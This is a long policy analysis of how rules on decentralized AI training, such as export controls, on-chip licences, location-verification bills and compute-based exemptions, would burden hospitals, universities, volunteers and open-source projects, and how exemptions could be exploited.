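Identifying every contributor would be a much bigger change. Many of INTELLECT-1's contributors chose to appear under names like "kiteman", and some would probably leave if they had to send a passport scan to a coordinator they don't know. The coordinator would also have to store the scans securely. Pluralis could hire someone to do that, but CrowdGPT's model card credits the project to a single GitHub account, whose owner might prefer to shut the project down.

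Legal uncertainty would be harder on hobbyists than on companies. Kryś and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the leading start-ups in decentralized training had raised about $145 million, which is enough to pay for lawyers and insurance. A volunteer coordinator would have to pay for legal advice personally or risk breaking the rules unknowingly.

Harm that spreads through shared software would be the hardest to contain. The size of the model is often just a setting, and Avraham and colleagues tested their methods on models with about a billion parameters before they trained the larger one. The same software can also serve both the uses that regulators want to encourage and those they fear. Kryś and colleagues list Flower Labs among the decentralized-training start-ups, and medical researchers use its open-source framework for federated learning. If Flower's developers were liable for the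 largest model anyone trained with their code, they might withdraw it or stop maintaining it, and hospitals would lose security updates because of someone else's training run.

Open research helps people who want to evade the rules as well as those who obey them, which is a real safety argument for restricting such software. Covenant-72B's participants compressed their updates to less than a hundredth of the original size with little loss of quality. Rahman had assumed a compression factor of 16 when simulating secret training runs, and raised it to 150 after Lidin and colleagues published their results. But the method is now public, and anyone planning a secret run can keep a copy. Holding the software's developers liable would mainly deter those who publish under their own names and fix bugs for everyone else.

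## Consumer graphics cards and earlier attempts to restrict them

Many Folding@home volunteers use graphics cards made for games, and so did most of the people who trained Pluralis-8B. A regulator who couldn't control these networks might try to control the cards instead. Governments and manufacturers have restricted consumer hardware several times for other reasons, so some of the effects on bystanders have already been observed.

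### The export rule that reached a gaming card

In October 2022, the United States began requiring licences to export the most powerful AI chips to China. The rule applied only to chips that were fast and could exchange at least 600 gigabytes per second with other chips. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card that went on sale that month for $1,599, met the speed threshold but had an ordinary connection of about 64 gigabytes per second, so it was exempt. Nvidia also made versions of its data-centre chips with slower connections, which it could legally sell to China.

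The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed that gap a year later. It dropped the connection test and relied mainly on total processing performance, the same speed-times-bits measure used in the 2026 rule on remote access. The RTX 4090 performs about 330 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its score is roughly 5,285, above the new limit of 4,800. In a notice to investors on 17 October 2023, Nvidia listed the card among the affected products, along with the A100 and H100.

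The bureau softened this with a licence exception, Notified Advanced Computing, for fast chips that aren't designed or marketed for data centres. An exporter who wanted to send RTX 4090s to China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo had to notify the bureau at least 25 days before, so that it could decide whether the shipment needed a licence. For a second group of countries, including Vietnam and Saudi Arabia, the exporter could use the exception without notifying anyone. In April, the bureau's follow-up rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2024), named this second route Advanced Computing Authorized. Shipments to most of Europe needed neither form of the exception.

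Buyers did not have to file anything in any of these cases. The exception was well designed in that respect, because it left any paperwork to a few exporters rather than to millions of gamers who couldn't handle it.

The rule still affected buyers through prices and supply. Trade press reports from late 2023 describe Chinese shops asking two or three times the official price of 12,999 yuan, and workshops moving the chips from gaming cards to boards suited to AI servers. American prices rose above $2,000. How much of this was due to the rule is unclear, since demand for AI chips was already growing, but a rush to buy before the rule took effect in November would explain the timing. If the reports are right, some of the AI users the bureau wanted to stop got the cards anyway, and gamers paid more for the rest.

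Nvidia's longer-term response was to release a slower card in China, the RTX 4090 D, in December 2023. It sold at the original card's old official price and scored about 4,707, just under the limit. It has 11% less computing power than the original, although Nvidia put the difference in games at about 5%. A Folding@home volunteer in Shanghai who bought one would therefore contribute at most about a tenth less computing than with the original. The next-generation RTX 5090 is also above the limit, and Nvidia again made a Chinese version just below it.

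In December 2025, the exception was still in *Part 740*, the Bureau of Industry and Security's list of licence exceptions. The bigger change since then concerns data-centre chips. EMSNow's *A Mixed Bag of Chips* describes a rule that lets exporters apply, case by case, to send H200-class chips to China after testing in the United States. The H200 is about three times as fast as the RTX 4090. The United States has thus loosened its China policy for some chips that are much better suited to training than the RTX 4090, but has kept the 4,800 limit that affected gamers.

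The bureau's connection test happened to spare gaming cards, but the bureau found that manufacturers could design around it and replaced it with a test that didn't spare those cards. Low-communication training could lead regulators to make a similar change, because it makes fast connections less important.

### Nvidia's brake on cryptocurrency mining

In early 2021, gamers could hardly find a graphics card, partly because people were buying them to mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Nvidia announced in February that its new RTX 3060 would detect Ethereum mining and run it at about half speed. From May it sold most of its other new gaming cards with the same limiter, under the label "Lite Hash Rate". It didn't slow cards that people already owned. Nvidia also launched a separate line of cards for miners, so it had a commercial reason for the limiter as well as a wish to please gamers.

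This is the nearest thing to a real test of a chip that slows down a forbidden kind of work. The limiter had an easy target. Ethereum mining consisted of guessing numbers, and every guess required the card to read 64 blocks of 128 bytes from random places in a table of several gigabytes. That is 8,192 bytes per guess. The RTX 3060 can read 360 gigabytes per second from its memory, so it could make at most

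360 × 10^9 / 8,192 ≈ 44 million guesses per second

Very few other programs read memory this way, as fast as the card allows, for days on end. Nvidia never explained exactly which signs its limiter detected, but said they were specific to Ethereum's algorithm.

There doesn't appear to be a documented case of the limiter slowing a scientific program, although nobody seems to have tested this systematically. Gamers, video editors and Folding@home volunteers mostly had no reason to notice it. The clearest cost to owners who didn't mine was probably a lower resale price, because miners paid more for cards without the limiter.

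The limiter was much less successful at stopping miners:

- **March 2021:** Nvidia accidentally published a test version of its driver, the software that operates the card, without the limiter. This was less than three weeks after the RTX 3060 went on sale.
- **August 2021:** A mining program recovered about 70% of the full speed on cards with a newer version of the limiter.
- **May 2022:** Another program recovered all of it.
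- **September 2022:** Ethereum stopped using mining altogether.
- **October 2022:** Nvidia released a driver that removed the limiter.

Nvidia's limiter lasted about 20 months, and miners could bypass it completely for the last five. Nvidia had said that nobody could remove the limiter because the chip, its firmware and the driver checked one another, but the first bypass came from the company's own mistake.

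A limiter for AI training would be harder to build than one for Ethereum mining. Every Ethereum miner had to use the same algorithm, whereas training programs differ in their models, data and timing, and somebody who wants to hide one can change all three. A limiter would also act immediately, while a monitoring system lets a person investigate a false alarm, like those from Rahman and Tajdari's detector, before the user is affected. If a limiter halved the speed of a program that always looked like training, every run would take twice as long, and the owner might never find out why. Even a perfect limiter would slow down lawful training, such as a student's image classifier.

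### Linux on the PlayStation 3

Sony's PlayStation 3 came with a feature that let owners install another operating system, usually Linux. Researchers liked it because the console had an unusually powerful processor for its price. At the University of Massachusetts Dartmouth, the physicist Gaurav Khanna linked 16 consoles to simulate black holes and the gravitational waves they produce. The US Air Force Research Laboratory bought more than 1,700 for a supercomputer.

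Sony left the option to install Linux out of a slimmer PlayStation 3 in 2009. On 1 April 2010 it released a software update that removed the option from older consoles too, citing security. A hacker had recently used Linux to get around some of the console's protections. Owners could refuse the update, but they then lost access to Sony's online network, and new games and films might not play.

Researchers didn't need the online network or new games, so a cluster that already ran Linux could skip the update and continue working. But the Air Force laboratory told Ars Technica in May 2010 that it would keep using the consoles it had but would struggle to replace any that failed, because consoles came back from Sony's repair service without the Linux option. The laboratory still finished its supercomputer that December, at a cost of about $2 million. Khanna's group went on using older consoles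 for years.

The update did not immediately end any well-known project, but clusters of this kind could now only shrink unless their owners found old consoles second-hand. Ordinary owners who used one console for both Linux and online games had to give up one of them. Many joined a class action, and in 2018, eight years after the update, Sony settled for $3.75 million, or up to $65 per owner. Folding@home's PlayStation program ran without Linux, so it kept working until Sony retired it in November 2012.

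Sony probably gave the researchers little thought, and it wasn't trying to stop anyone from building a supercomputer. A regulator who asked manufacturers to control chips through updates would rely on the same power to remove a feature after the sale. Universities expect equipment to do in its fourth year what it did in its first, and they often buy it with a grant that can't be reopened.

### Licences on the chip and fixed sets

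When the Bureau of Industry and Security brought the RTX 4090 under its export controls, it also asked for technical ideas that would let it exempt such chips without helping anyone train large models. *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (Kulp, Gonzales and colleagues, 2024), from the research institute RAND, proposes two in response. Under both proposals, a manufacturer could export a chip more freely if it built the mechanism into the chip.

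The first is offline licensing. It could work like this:

1. The manufacturer gives each chip its own identity and a way to check digital signatures.
2. The owner gets a licence for that chip, a small signed file that allows a limited period or amount of use.
3. The chip counts down as the owner uses it.
4. When the licence runs out, the chip stops or slows down until the owner loads a new one.

If somebody smuggles the chip, the issuer can refuse to renew its licence. The licensing is "offline" because the chip doesn't have to contact anyone. The owner can download the licence file on another computer and carry it over on a memory stick.

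The second idea is a fixed set, in which the manufacturer or installer decides which chips belong together and each chip allows fast communication only with the others in its set. A gaming card might be its own set, and a server with eight chips might be one set. Someone who bought a thousand gaming cards could still use each of them separately but couldn't link them into something like a supercomputer.

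A licence could expire by date or by use. If it expired after 30 days, a student who left a computer switched off over a long summer would have to renew the licence before the card worked again. That would be a minor nuisance, since Folding@home needs an internet connection to deliver work units anyway. But BOINC lets volunteers store several days of work for a computer that is rarely online, so a licence of only a day or two could run out before the computer finished that work.

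A licence based on use wouldn't expire while the computer was off, but it would most burden the volunteers who donate the most computing time. If it allowed 500 hours at full speed, a gamer who plays ten hours a week would renew about once a year, while a volunteer who runs Folding@home day and night would renew every three weeks. The issuer might also find constant use suspicious, because someone training a model would be expected to use a card that way. The fixed set would hardly affect either person, as long as the card could still use the computer's own processor and the home internet connection.

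The fixed set is the bigger problem for a laboratory that recombines second-hand cards. Suppose a small laboratory buys eight used cards from eight people and puts them in one machine to train a model with a billion parameters. In the ordinary method, each card sends about 3.5 gigabytes to the others at every step, which takes 0.14 seconds at 25 gigabytes per second. If the cards belonged to different sets and could exchange only 1 gigabyte per second, sending the same data would take 3.5 seconds. If the calculation itself takes one second, each step would go from 1.14 to 4.5 seconds, so training would take about four times as long.

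The laboratory could ask the manufacturer to put the cards in a new set, but it would need proof of ownership, and manufacturers have little interest in helping second-hand buyers. It could also switch to a low-communication method in which the cards exchange results only every 500 steps. The delay would then average 0.007 seconds per step, which hardly matters. Anybody trying to evade the control could do the same, so the control would mainly hinder people whose work requires frequent exchanges, such as physicists who split one simulation over several cards.

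A lower speed limit wouldn't solve this. If each of INTELLECT-1's machines sent one byte for each of the model's 10 billion parameters every 38 minutes, it averaged about 35 megabits per second, which a good home connection can handle. A limit that stopped this kind of training would have to be lower than the speeds of the internet connections volunteers already use, so there may be no suitable limit.

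Licences would create a different problem for the laboratory as the cards aged. Nvidia released the GTX 1080 in 2016 and stopped regular driver updates for it in October 2025. The card still works with the last driver. If it had needed a licence and Nvidia had closed the licensing service when it stopped those updates, the card would have become useless unless Nvidia had first issued a permanent licence.

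A hospital with a server behind a firewall could load an offline licence by hand, so its security staff wouldn't need to open the network to the issuer. But someone would have to remember each renewal. If each of the 49 hospitals that trained the brain-tumour model had a 1% chance of missing a renewal in a given month, the chance of at least one missing it would be 1 − 0.99^49, or 39%. Federated averaging can continue without one hospital, but training would exclude its patients' data until the card worked again.

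The same server may also run software that doctors use, such as a program that reads scans. A lapsed licence would then interrupt patient care as well as research. A long grace period would reduce this risk, but it would also benefit smugglers.

A fixed set would cause a hospital fewer problems, because most sites in that project used a single workstation, and the model travelled over the internet at speeds far below any sensible limit. The main exception is a server with several chips. If one chip failed, its replacement wouldn't belong to the old set, and the hospital would have to wait for someone authorised to add it.

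All of these burdens are predictions, since nobody sells consumer cards with either mechanism. They would also depend on where manufacturers used the mechanisms. One built only into cards for China would not affect a volunteer in Ohio. But manufacturers sell the same chip designs in many countries, so they might find it cheaper to build the mechanism into every card and switch it off where it isn't needed.

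### Location-verification bills in Congress

On-chip licences and fixed sets are still ideas, but Congress is close to requiring some form of location check for exported AI chips. The main bill, the Chip Security Act, is meant to detect smuggling to China and had not become law as of 5 December 2026.

Tom Cotton introduced the *Chip Security Act* (S. 1705) in the U.S. Senate on 8 May 2025, and the Senate referred it to the Banking Committee. Bill Huizenga introduced a House version, H.R. 3447, a week later. The House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42–0 on 26 March 2026 to send an amended version to the full House, according to the *Chip Security Act* page on the bill tracker wtfvote.us.

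Since then, supporters have tried to pass the measure as part of the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. By mid-October the House had passed its version, but only the Armed Services Committee had approved the Senate's (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach three chip bills, including this one. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Scott's approval was the last one needed and that congressional leaders were about to release the combined text. Both chambers still have to pass the combined text, and the president has to sign it.

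Only some versions of the bill cover gaming cards. The table also lists the AI Overwatch Act, another of the three bills, which restricts chip sales but doesn't require location checks.

| Text | Stage of this text | Gaming cards |
|---|---|---|
| S. 1705, May 2025 | Introduced and referred to committee | Included if they are above the export limit |
| House draft of the Chip Security Act, July 2025 | Draft | In the definition, but the government wouldn't have to require checks for them |
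| Huizenga's amendment, June 2026 | Submitted for the House defence bill | Excluded |
| AI Overwatch Act | One of the three bills for the final defence bill | Excluded |

S. 1705 covers every product in the export categories that include the RTX 4090. It would have required a location check on each exported card within 180 days of becoming law. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* reports that the bill's supporters say they always had data-centre chips in mind. The wording didn't limit the bill to those chips, so the later changes mattered. The first came in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), two months after S. 1705.

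The clearest exclusion is in Huizenga's amendment, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which leaves out chips and products "not designed or marketed for use in a data center". The *AI Overwatch Final Bill Text* uses the same words. This wording probably protects the RTX 4090 and 5090, especially since the licence for Nvidia's gaming drivers has forbidden most data-centre use for years. Whether it protects workstation cards is less certain. Nvidia sells its RTX PRO 6000 in workstation and server editions with the same amount of memory, and a university might own both.

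Huizenga's amendment has other limits that would help bystanders. It doesn't authorise location requirements for chips inside the United States, so American universities, hospitals and volunteers would be unaffected. It also doesn't direct the Commerce Department to require location checks that need a physical change to the chip, kill switches, or features that block use in certain places. S. 1705 would have required the department to study ways to verify what a chip is computing and to disable smuggled chips. The amendment drops both requirements but still lets the department study any other method it thinks appropriate.

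Foreign universities and hospitals with data-centre chips would face more requirements. The amendment covers transfers within a foreign country as well as exports, so a laboratory in Brazil that sold used H100s to another Brazilian laboratory might have to show that the chips were protected by an approved method. The department could also keep a record of each chip's location and current user. It would have a year to write the rules, instead of the 180 days in S. 1705.

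The firewall also matters here, because one permitted way to check a chip's location is to time its reply to a trusted server. If a hospital in Singapore sent all its traffic through a security system that added ten milliseconds, the maximum distance calculated from the reply time would increase by about 1,500 kilometres, and the larger area could include several other countries. If the firewall blocked the request, the server would receive no reply. The department could require a report of any failed check, after giving the owner a reasonable time to fix the problem.

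The hospital might have an alternative, because the amendment also allows periodic on-site inspections and written confirmation from a company that the Commerce Department trusts. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, complains that inspections needn't be random, so a smuggler could move chips before the inspectors came. A hospital would find a scheduled visit much easier than a surprise one. But the department, not the hospital, decides which methods count.

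The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the chip-tracking requirements "potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, who supports the bill, said that Nvidia's staff had privately told him they could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress’ Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that location features would give attackers a new way into the systems that use these chips. This would affect honest owners most, because they would leave the features switched on.

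Some chips will be tracked whether or not the bill passes. Faisal reports that on 30 November, Nvidia said it would require companies outside the United States that rent out its AI chips to install its monitoring software, Fleet Intelligence, which can track chips for American government audits. A university abroad that rents from one of these companies could be using tracked chips before Congress votes.

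## Which exemptions work and which open loopholes

Nearly every countermeasure would burden some people it isn't aimed at. The table gives the main burden on each group. Most entries are predictions, or calculations from the text of the draft treaty, which is stricter than anything a government has adopted. The two observed burdens come from an American export rule and Sony's security update, which had other aims.

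| Group | Workload monitoring | Hardware controls | Network liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone users | A record of when the owner is at home and asleep (predicted) | A round with 6,500 phones has ten times the memory the treaty allows (calculated) | Users opt out, which weakens privacy for the rest (predicted) |
| Hospitals | Inspectors read patient records at 49 sites, which takes almost a year (calculated) | A lapsed chip licence takes a hospital out of the training (predicted) | Developers withdraw the software that hospitals share (predicted) |
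| Volunteers | Inspectors or sensors in people's homes (predicted) | Dearer or slower gaming cards (observed) | Volunteers who can't check what they are running stop lending their machines (predicted) |
| Universities | Thousands of alarms about lawful jobs (calculated) | Registration of clusters above 16 H100s (calculated); console clusters that couldn't replace broken machines (observed) | Staff have to vet what every user trains (predicted) |
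| Open-source projects | Contributors have to give their real names (predicted) | Every Covenant-72B participant registers a server (calculated) | Volunteer coordinators pay for legal advice or give up (predicted) |

Lawmakers could exempt these groups, but an exemption broad enough to cover a hospital federation may also cover a large training run disguised as one.

### A floor on total training compute

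The simplest exemption covers every training run below a certain number of FLOP. The draft treaty sets this floor at 10^22 FLOP, and the EU's threshold of 10^23 FLOP for general-purpose models works in much the same way. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) acknowledge that compute is an imperfect proxy for what a model can do. But compute combines the size of the model and the amount of data in one number, and small developers can estimate it themselves. The Commission raised its initial figure because its examples of models below 10^23 FLOP were research models from universities and non-profits, which it didn't think the AI Act should cover.

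Either compute threshold would exempt phone keyboard models, the brain-tumour federation and most student projects. INTELLECT-1's training compute was below the European threshold but six times the treaty's.

An inspector could sometimes clear people by looking only at their hardware. An RTX 4090 that trained at half its rated 16-bit speed all year would perform about 5.2 × 10^21 operations, roughly half the treaty's floor, so the inspector wouldn't need to know how its owner used it. A server with eight H100s could pass the floor in about 15 days, so the inspector would need to know what it had been running. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe "compute accounting", in which the operator logs what each chip does and a verifier checks the log, perhaps by rerunning some of the jobs. The operator then shows that the chip-hours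 left unaccounted for are too few for a forbidden run.

A developer could use the exemption for a large run by presenting each stage as a new model. Ten stages of 9 × 10^21 FLOP, each continuing from the last, would produce a model trained with nine times the treaty's floor, although no stage exceeded it. The law therefore has to add up compute across stages. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains that the Commission's guidelines treat any later development by the original provider as part of the same model. The larger model's compute also counts toward a smaller model distilled from it, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). To stop developers from lowering their total by choosing a different number format, Scher and colleagues count operations either as 16-bit equivalents or in the format the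 developer used, whichever gives the higher total.

Cumulative counting can deny exemptions to groups that add little compute themselves. The hospitals that adapt MedGemma start from a model that may have taken 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP, so they would exceed all of these floors if that total counted against them. The Commission avoids this by judging outsiders mainly on the compute they add. But two groups pretending to be independent could then pass a model back and forth, each adding slightly less than the limit. To prevent that, the law should treat people who act together as one developer.

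### A floor on hardware at each site

A law could instead exempt any site with fewer than, say, 16 H100s. This would spare home volunteers, hospitals with one workstation and professors with a single server. They would not have to file anything, and an inspector would only have to count chips.

On its own, this floor is nearly useless against a determined evader. A hundred sites with 16 chips each would have 1,600 chips in total without having to declare any, and Rahman's simulation suggests that low-communication methods would let such sites train together. Scher and Thiergart warned in 2024 that sites with around 5,000 chips might combine for a large run, and that governments might have to monitor even relatively small data centres.

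The law therefore needs a rule for adding up linked sites, and the choice of link determines who gets caught:

- **Fast cables:** This test covers a university building full of servers but misses training over ordinary internet connections.
- **Common ownership:** This covers a company with many small sites. It also covers a university whose laboratories have nothing to do with one another, and it misses a network of strangers.
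- **The same model:** This covers everyone who helps to train one model, whoever owns the machines. It leaves out Folding@home's simulations and three unrelated servers in one basement.

Counting all the sites that train the same model together is the fairest test but the hardest to enforce, because the inspector needs records from more than one owner. Kryś and colleagues think that how much data a site exchanges, and with which addresses, might reveal a divided run, but they expect detection to be difficult unless cloud providers share information. The draft treaty also forbids owners to rotate chips among sites to defeat monitoring, which covers anyone who moves chips to keep each site below the limit when it is inspected.

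Even this test would add together the compute of the 49 hospitals that trained the brain-tumour model. They should still be exempt, because their combined total was thousands of times below the treaty's compute floor. A per-site floor is useful for deciding where to send inspectors first, but whether anyone has broken a rule should depend on the run's total compute.

### What the rule against splitting cash deposits did to innocent people

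Rahman suggests that regulators could audit organisations suspected of hiding purchases of computing equipment, much as they look for cash payments split to avoid a report. Banks have dealt with this kind of splitting for decades.

Under the US Bank Secrecy Act, a bank has to report any cash transaction above $10,000. If it knows that several transactions on one day are by or for the same person, it adds them together. Deliberately dividing a deposit to avoid the report is a crime, known as structuring, even if the money is legal. Banks also report suspicious patterns of smaller deposits, and they are not allowed to tell the customer.

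Carole Hinders ran a cash-only Mexican restaurant in Iowa and regularly deposited less than $10,000 at a time. In 2013 the Internal Revenue Service seized nearly $33,000 from her account without charging her with any crime. She got it back more than a year later, after newspapers reported the case. In 2017 the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration examined a sample of such seizures and found that about nine in ten involved legally earned money. Congress changed the law in 2019, and the service can now seize money for structuring only if it came from a crime or the owner was hiding another crime.

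Software that looked for divided training runs would probably flag legitimate work on university clusters and in hospital federations. Many university clusters stop every job after a day or two so that other users get a turn, so a student whose training takes a week has to split it into several jobs. A hospital federation runs small, similar jobs at many sites.

A rule for computing should therefore require officials to add up the pieces before accusing anyone. If the student's seven pieces total 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP, the student is below the treaty's floor and has no reason to hide anything. Penalties should require both a total above the limit and an intention to evade it. Officials should also have to show the total before they seize any machines, since a laboratory that lost its server for a year might not survive even if it eventually won its case.

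The banking rules also let a bank file one notice to exempt an established business that often handles large amounts of cash, and then stop reporting each of the business's deposits. A similar notice for a computing project would save the project and the regulator a lot of repeated paperwork.

### Exempting universities

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act shows how an exemption by institution might look. The governor signed it in December 2025 and amendments to it in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. From 1 January 2027, developers of models above 10^26 FLOP will have to publish information about those models and report serious incidents, but the heaviest duties will apply only to developers with annual revenues above $500 million.

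The New York State Senate's *§ 1426. Exceptions* (2026) exempts accredited colleges and universities in New York "to the extent" that they are doing academic research on AI models. It also exempts Empire AI, a research computing consortium. None of them has to file anything. An inspector could confirm a university's accreditation in minutes, but to find out whether a particular model was academic research, the inspector would have to read funding agreements and follow what happened to the model afterwards.

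New York's university exemption currently spares hardly anyone. The 96-chip university cluster would need about 33 years to reach the threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* points out that California's SB 53 has the same threshold and no university exemption, but the difference barely matters when the threshold is that high. It would matter if lawmakers copied New York's wording into a rule with a threshold as low as the treaty's, because universities would then be exempt while an independent hospital or a hobbyist doing the same work would not.

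A company could exploit a university exemption by paying a university to carry out a large run and then taking the model. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), in the version the legislature first passed, partly addressed this. If a developer transferred all its intellectual property rights in a model, the recipient took over the developer's duties. A university might have prevented this transfer of duties by keeping even a minor right.

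The amended text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law, in relation to transparency* (2026), no longer contains this clause. But it covers anyone who "initiated the training", and its definition of a person includes a group "acting in concert". Those words might cover a company that commissioned the run, but probably not one that only bought the finished model. The first version also covered expensive models distilled from larger ones, but the amendments removed that provision.

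Lawmakers could close the gap by ending the exemption when anyone uses, buys or licenses the model commercially, and by passing the duties to that party. They would still have to decide whether a university loses the exemption when it publishes the weights. Ending it would penalize open science, but keeping it would let a company fund an open model and download it like everyone else. This choice matters less if the exemption also has a size limit, which New York's lacks.

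### Exempting research and medicine

The EU AI Act exempts activities rather than institutions. *Article 2* excludes models developed and used for the "sole purpose" of scientific research. It separately excludes research and testing before a model goes on the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. *Recital 25* gives respect for the freedom of science as one of the reasons.

Researchers don't have to file anything to use the research exemption, and a hospital or an amateur can qualify as well as a university. But the exemption is narrower than many of them might expect. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) warns that a demonstration on a website can count as an AI system and bring an academic group under the Act. In medicine, *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* says that a trial in a clinic may count as real-world testing, while a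 purely technical check may not. A hospital that tried its research model on a few real patients might therefore lose the exemption without realising it.

Purpose is also hard to verify, because the same code can train a research model or a product. An inspector could read the grant application and the contracts, but these show only what people said they intended. A large developer could describe its training as research until release, since the exclusion for work before release has no size limit. A sensible condition would end the exemption at the first use outside research, including use inside the company, and would cap the size of exempt runs.

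The draft treaty's exceptions cover medical technology, self-driving vehicles, safety evaluations and other activities that the head of its technical body considers safe. The technical body has to authorise each exception, so inspectors would know that a training run existed, but they would still have to decide whether a large model that interprets video and answers questions was really a driving system.

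The Commission's guidelines contain a better test, based on what a model can do. An inspector can check that without judging anyone's motives. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP is above the European threshold, but the Commission doesn't consider it general-purpose if it can only transcribe speech. The same is true of models that only play chess or only simulate the weather. A tumour detector would easily qualify for the same exemption.

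The test works only once there is a model to examine. Scher and colleagues chose compute limits because, as they point out, nobody can confidently predict a new AI's capabilities before training it. Testing capabilities suits a law that applies when a model is released. Under a treaty that requires runs to be approved in advance, it could serve only as a second check, with copies of the model tested during training and the run stopped if the model turned out to be more general than its developer had declared.

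### Why "federated learning" is a poor legal category

If a law exempted federated learning by name to protect hospitals and phone users, a company training a large language model across several sites could also claim the exemption. DiLoCo, a method for this kind of training, is a variant of federated averaging.

An exemption could exclude methods that update the shared model with momentum, as DiLoCo normally does, but this wouldn't help much. Federated-learning researchers also use momentum on the server, so the law would restrict some of the people the exemption was meant to protect. To get around this, a developer could also drop the momentum and accept a worse model.

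The other common definition is that the data stay where they are. An inspector could confirm that no records left a site, but a company could meet this definition by placing part of its training data at each of its own data centres and not moving it afterwards. The law could require that the data originated at the site, as a patient's scan does at a hospital. That would exclude data the company had copied to its data centres, but not a large firm that collected its customers' data separately in each country. It might also exclude Google's newer keyboard system, which uploads encrypted text to sealed servers.

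Each of these repairs makes the definition longer, and none limits the size of the model. A cap on total compute would do that directly. A tumour detector would then qualify for the exemption because it is small, and lawmakers wouldn't need to define federated learning. The term may still be useful for other purposes, such as deciding which projects shouldn't have to show their training data to an inspector.

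### Signed software and limited traffic

Some exemptions could depend on what the machines are able to do. A volunteer's computer might be exempt if it ran only programs that a known project had cryptographically signed. Volunteers would not have to file anything, because the project would publish its programs and an inspector could compare them with the signed versions. This would suit Folding@home, whose server already decides what volunteers' machines run.

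A signature proves only who approved a program, so whoever holds the signing key could approve one that trains a large model. To rely on signatures, a regulator would need a public log like Google's and firm limits on model size written into the signed code. This would be very tiresome for students and other researchers who rewrite their programs every day.

Limits on network traffic are less intrusive, because an inspector can measure traffic without seeing any code. Scher and Thiergart considered them especially promising. In their example, 128 chips have fast connections to one another but a very slow connection to the outside. That connection can carry a chatbot's answers but not the updates from ordinary training. A university could run existing models on such a cluster without explaining every job, although the 128 chips could still train a fair-sized model by themselves.

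A traffic limit becomes less effective as training needs less traffic. Covenant-72B's participants compressed their updates to less than a hundredth of their original size, so a limit that seemed safe before that project would have been much too high afterwards. A regulator could keep lowering the limit, but each reduction would also affect hospitals that use federated learning and physicists who exchange data legitimately.

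The draft treaty mentions another technical limit, on the numerical precision of chips, to separate AI from other work. AI mostly uses numbers of 16 bits or fewer, while many climate and physics programs use 64. A university could perhaps keep a cluster unmonitored if its chips were slow at low-precision arithmetic. This might work well for a dedicated climate computer, but it would be much less useful on a campus where climate scientists and AI students share machines, or for protein simulations, which mostly use 32-bit numbers.

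### One registration for each project

Under the last design, a coordinator registers the project once, and participants file nothing. The coordinator reports the model's size, the training code, the expected number of tokens, the total compute and a contact person. Participants' machines don't count as one cluster just because they are working on the registered project. A university cluster that exceeds the treaty's limit on its own would still count, because the exemption only prevents different participants' machines from being counted together.

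Existing rules already contain most of what a workable exemption would need. The law firm Freshfields notes that the Commission's guidelines usually make the coordinator responsible for a jointly built model. The RAISE Act requires the largest developers to file a disclosure statement with their names, addresses, main owners and contacts. They must renew it every two years, or sooner if something important changes, and the state publishes a list of filers without their contact details. A small project could file a much shorter version.

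An inspector could estimate the training compute from the declared parameter count and amount of training data, using C = 6ND, and compare the result with the project's public progress charts. The inspector could also count the parameters in the finished weights and rerun a short stretch of training to confirm that the published code produces the model. These checks don't require access to patients' scans or updates from individual phones.

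The organizers of a large run could misuse the exemption by registering parts of the same model separately. The law should therefore apply a single cap to the model and everyone working together to train it, rather than a cap to each registration. A project that continued training its model the following year would have to carry over the earlier total.

Projects without a coordinator couldn't register, which is useful. The Tornado Cash cases may encourage organisers to give up control to escape liability. Registration could counter that incentive if the law also protected participants in registered projects from liability for the finished model, unless they knew the registration was false. Contributors would then have a reason to prefer a project that somebody could stop.

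### A cap of 10^22 FLOP a year

Suppose the law exempts registered projects that use at most 10^22 FLOP a year for training. The keyboard estimate assumes Google trains 20 language models four times a year, each time with as much compute as its 85-day English run. The student project trains a model with one billion parameters on 20 billion tokens.

| Project | Training compute in a year | Compared with the cap | Exempt? |
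|---|---|---|---|
| Phone keyboard, 80 training runs | 4.4 × 10^20 FLOP | 23 times below | Yes |
| Brain-tumour federation | 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP | 8,000 times below | Yes |
| Folding@home simulations | None | – | Yes |
| Student project | 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP | 83 times below | Yes |
| Covenant-72B | 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP | 48 times above | No |

Google would make one filing for millions of phones. All 80 runs would fit under the cap even if the regulator added them up, but a future keyboard model with three billion parameters could reach the cap in a single run. The law should count only training that contributes to a shared model, not adapters for individual users.

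The hospitals in the brain-tumour project could have filed through the University of Pennsylvania, which ran the server. Exempting them would remove the need for inspectors at 49 sites. The exemption would be more restrictive for an alliance that adapted large language models. By the earlier estimates, fine-tuning a model with 70 billion parameters takes 4.2 × 10^21 FLOP, so the alliance could do it twice a year but not three times. If each research team registered its own model, all three would fall within the limit. That seems reasonable for three unrelated medical models, but not for three versions of the same one.

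Folding@home qualifies only because the cap excludes computation other than training. If the cap counted all arithmetic, the network would pass 10^22 operations in about nine days at its October 2025 speed. A project that sent volunteers neural networks to train would have to declare that training.

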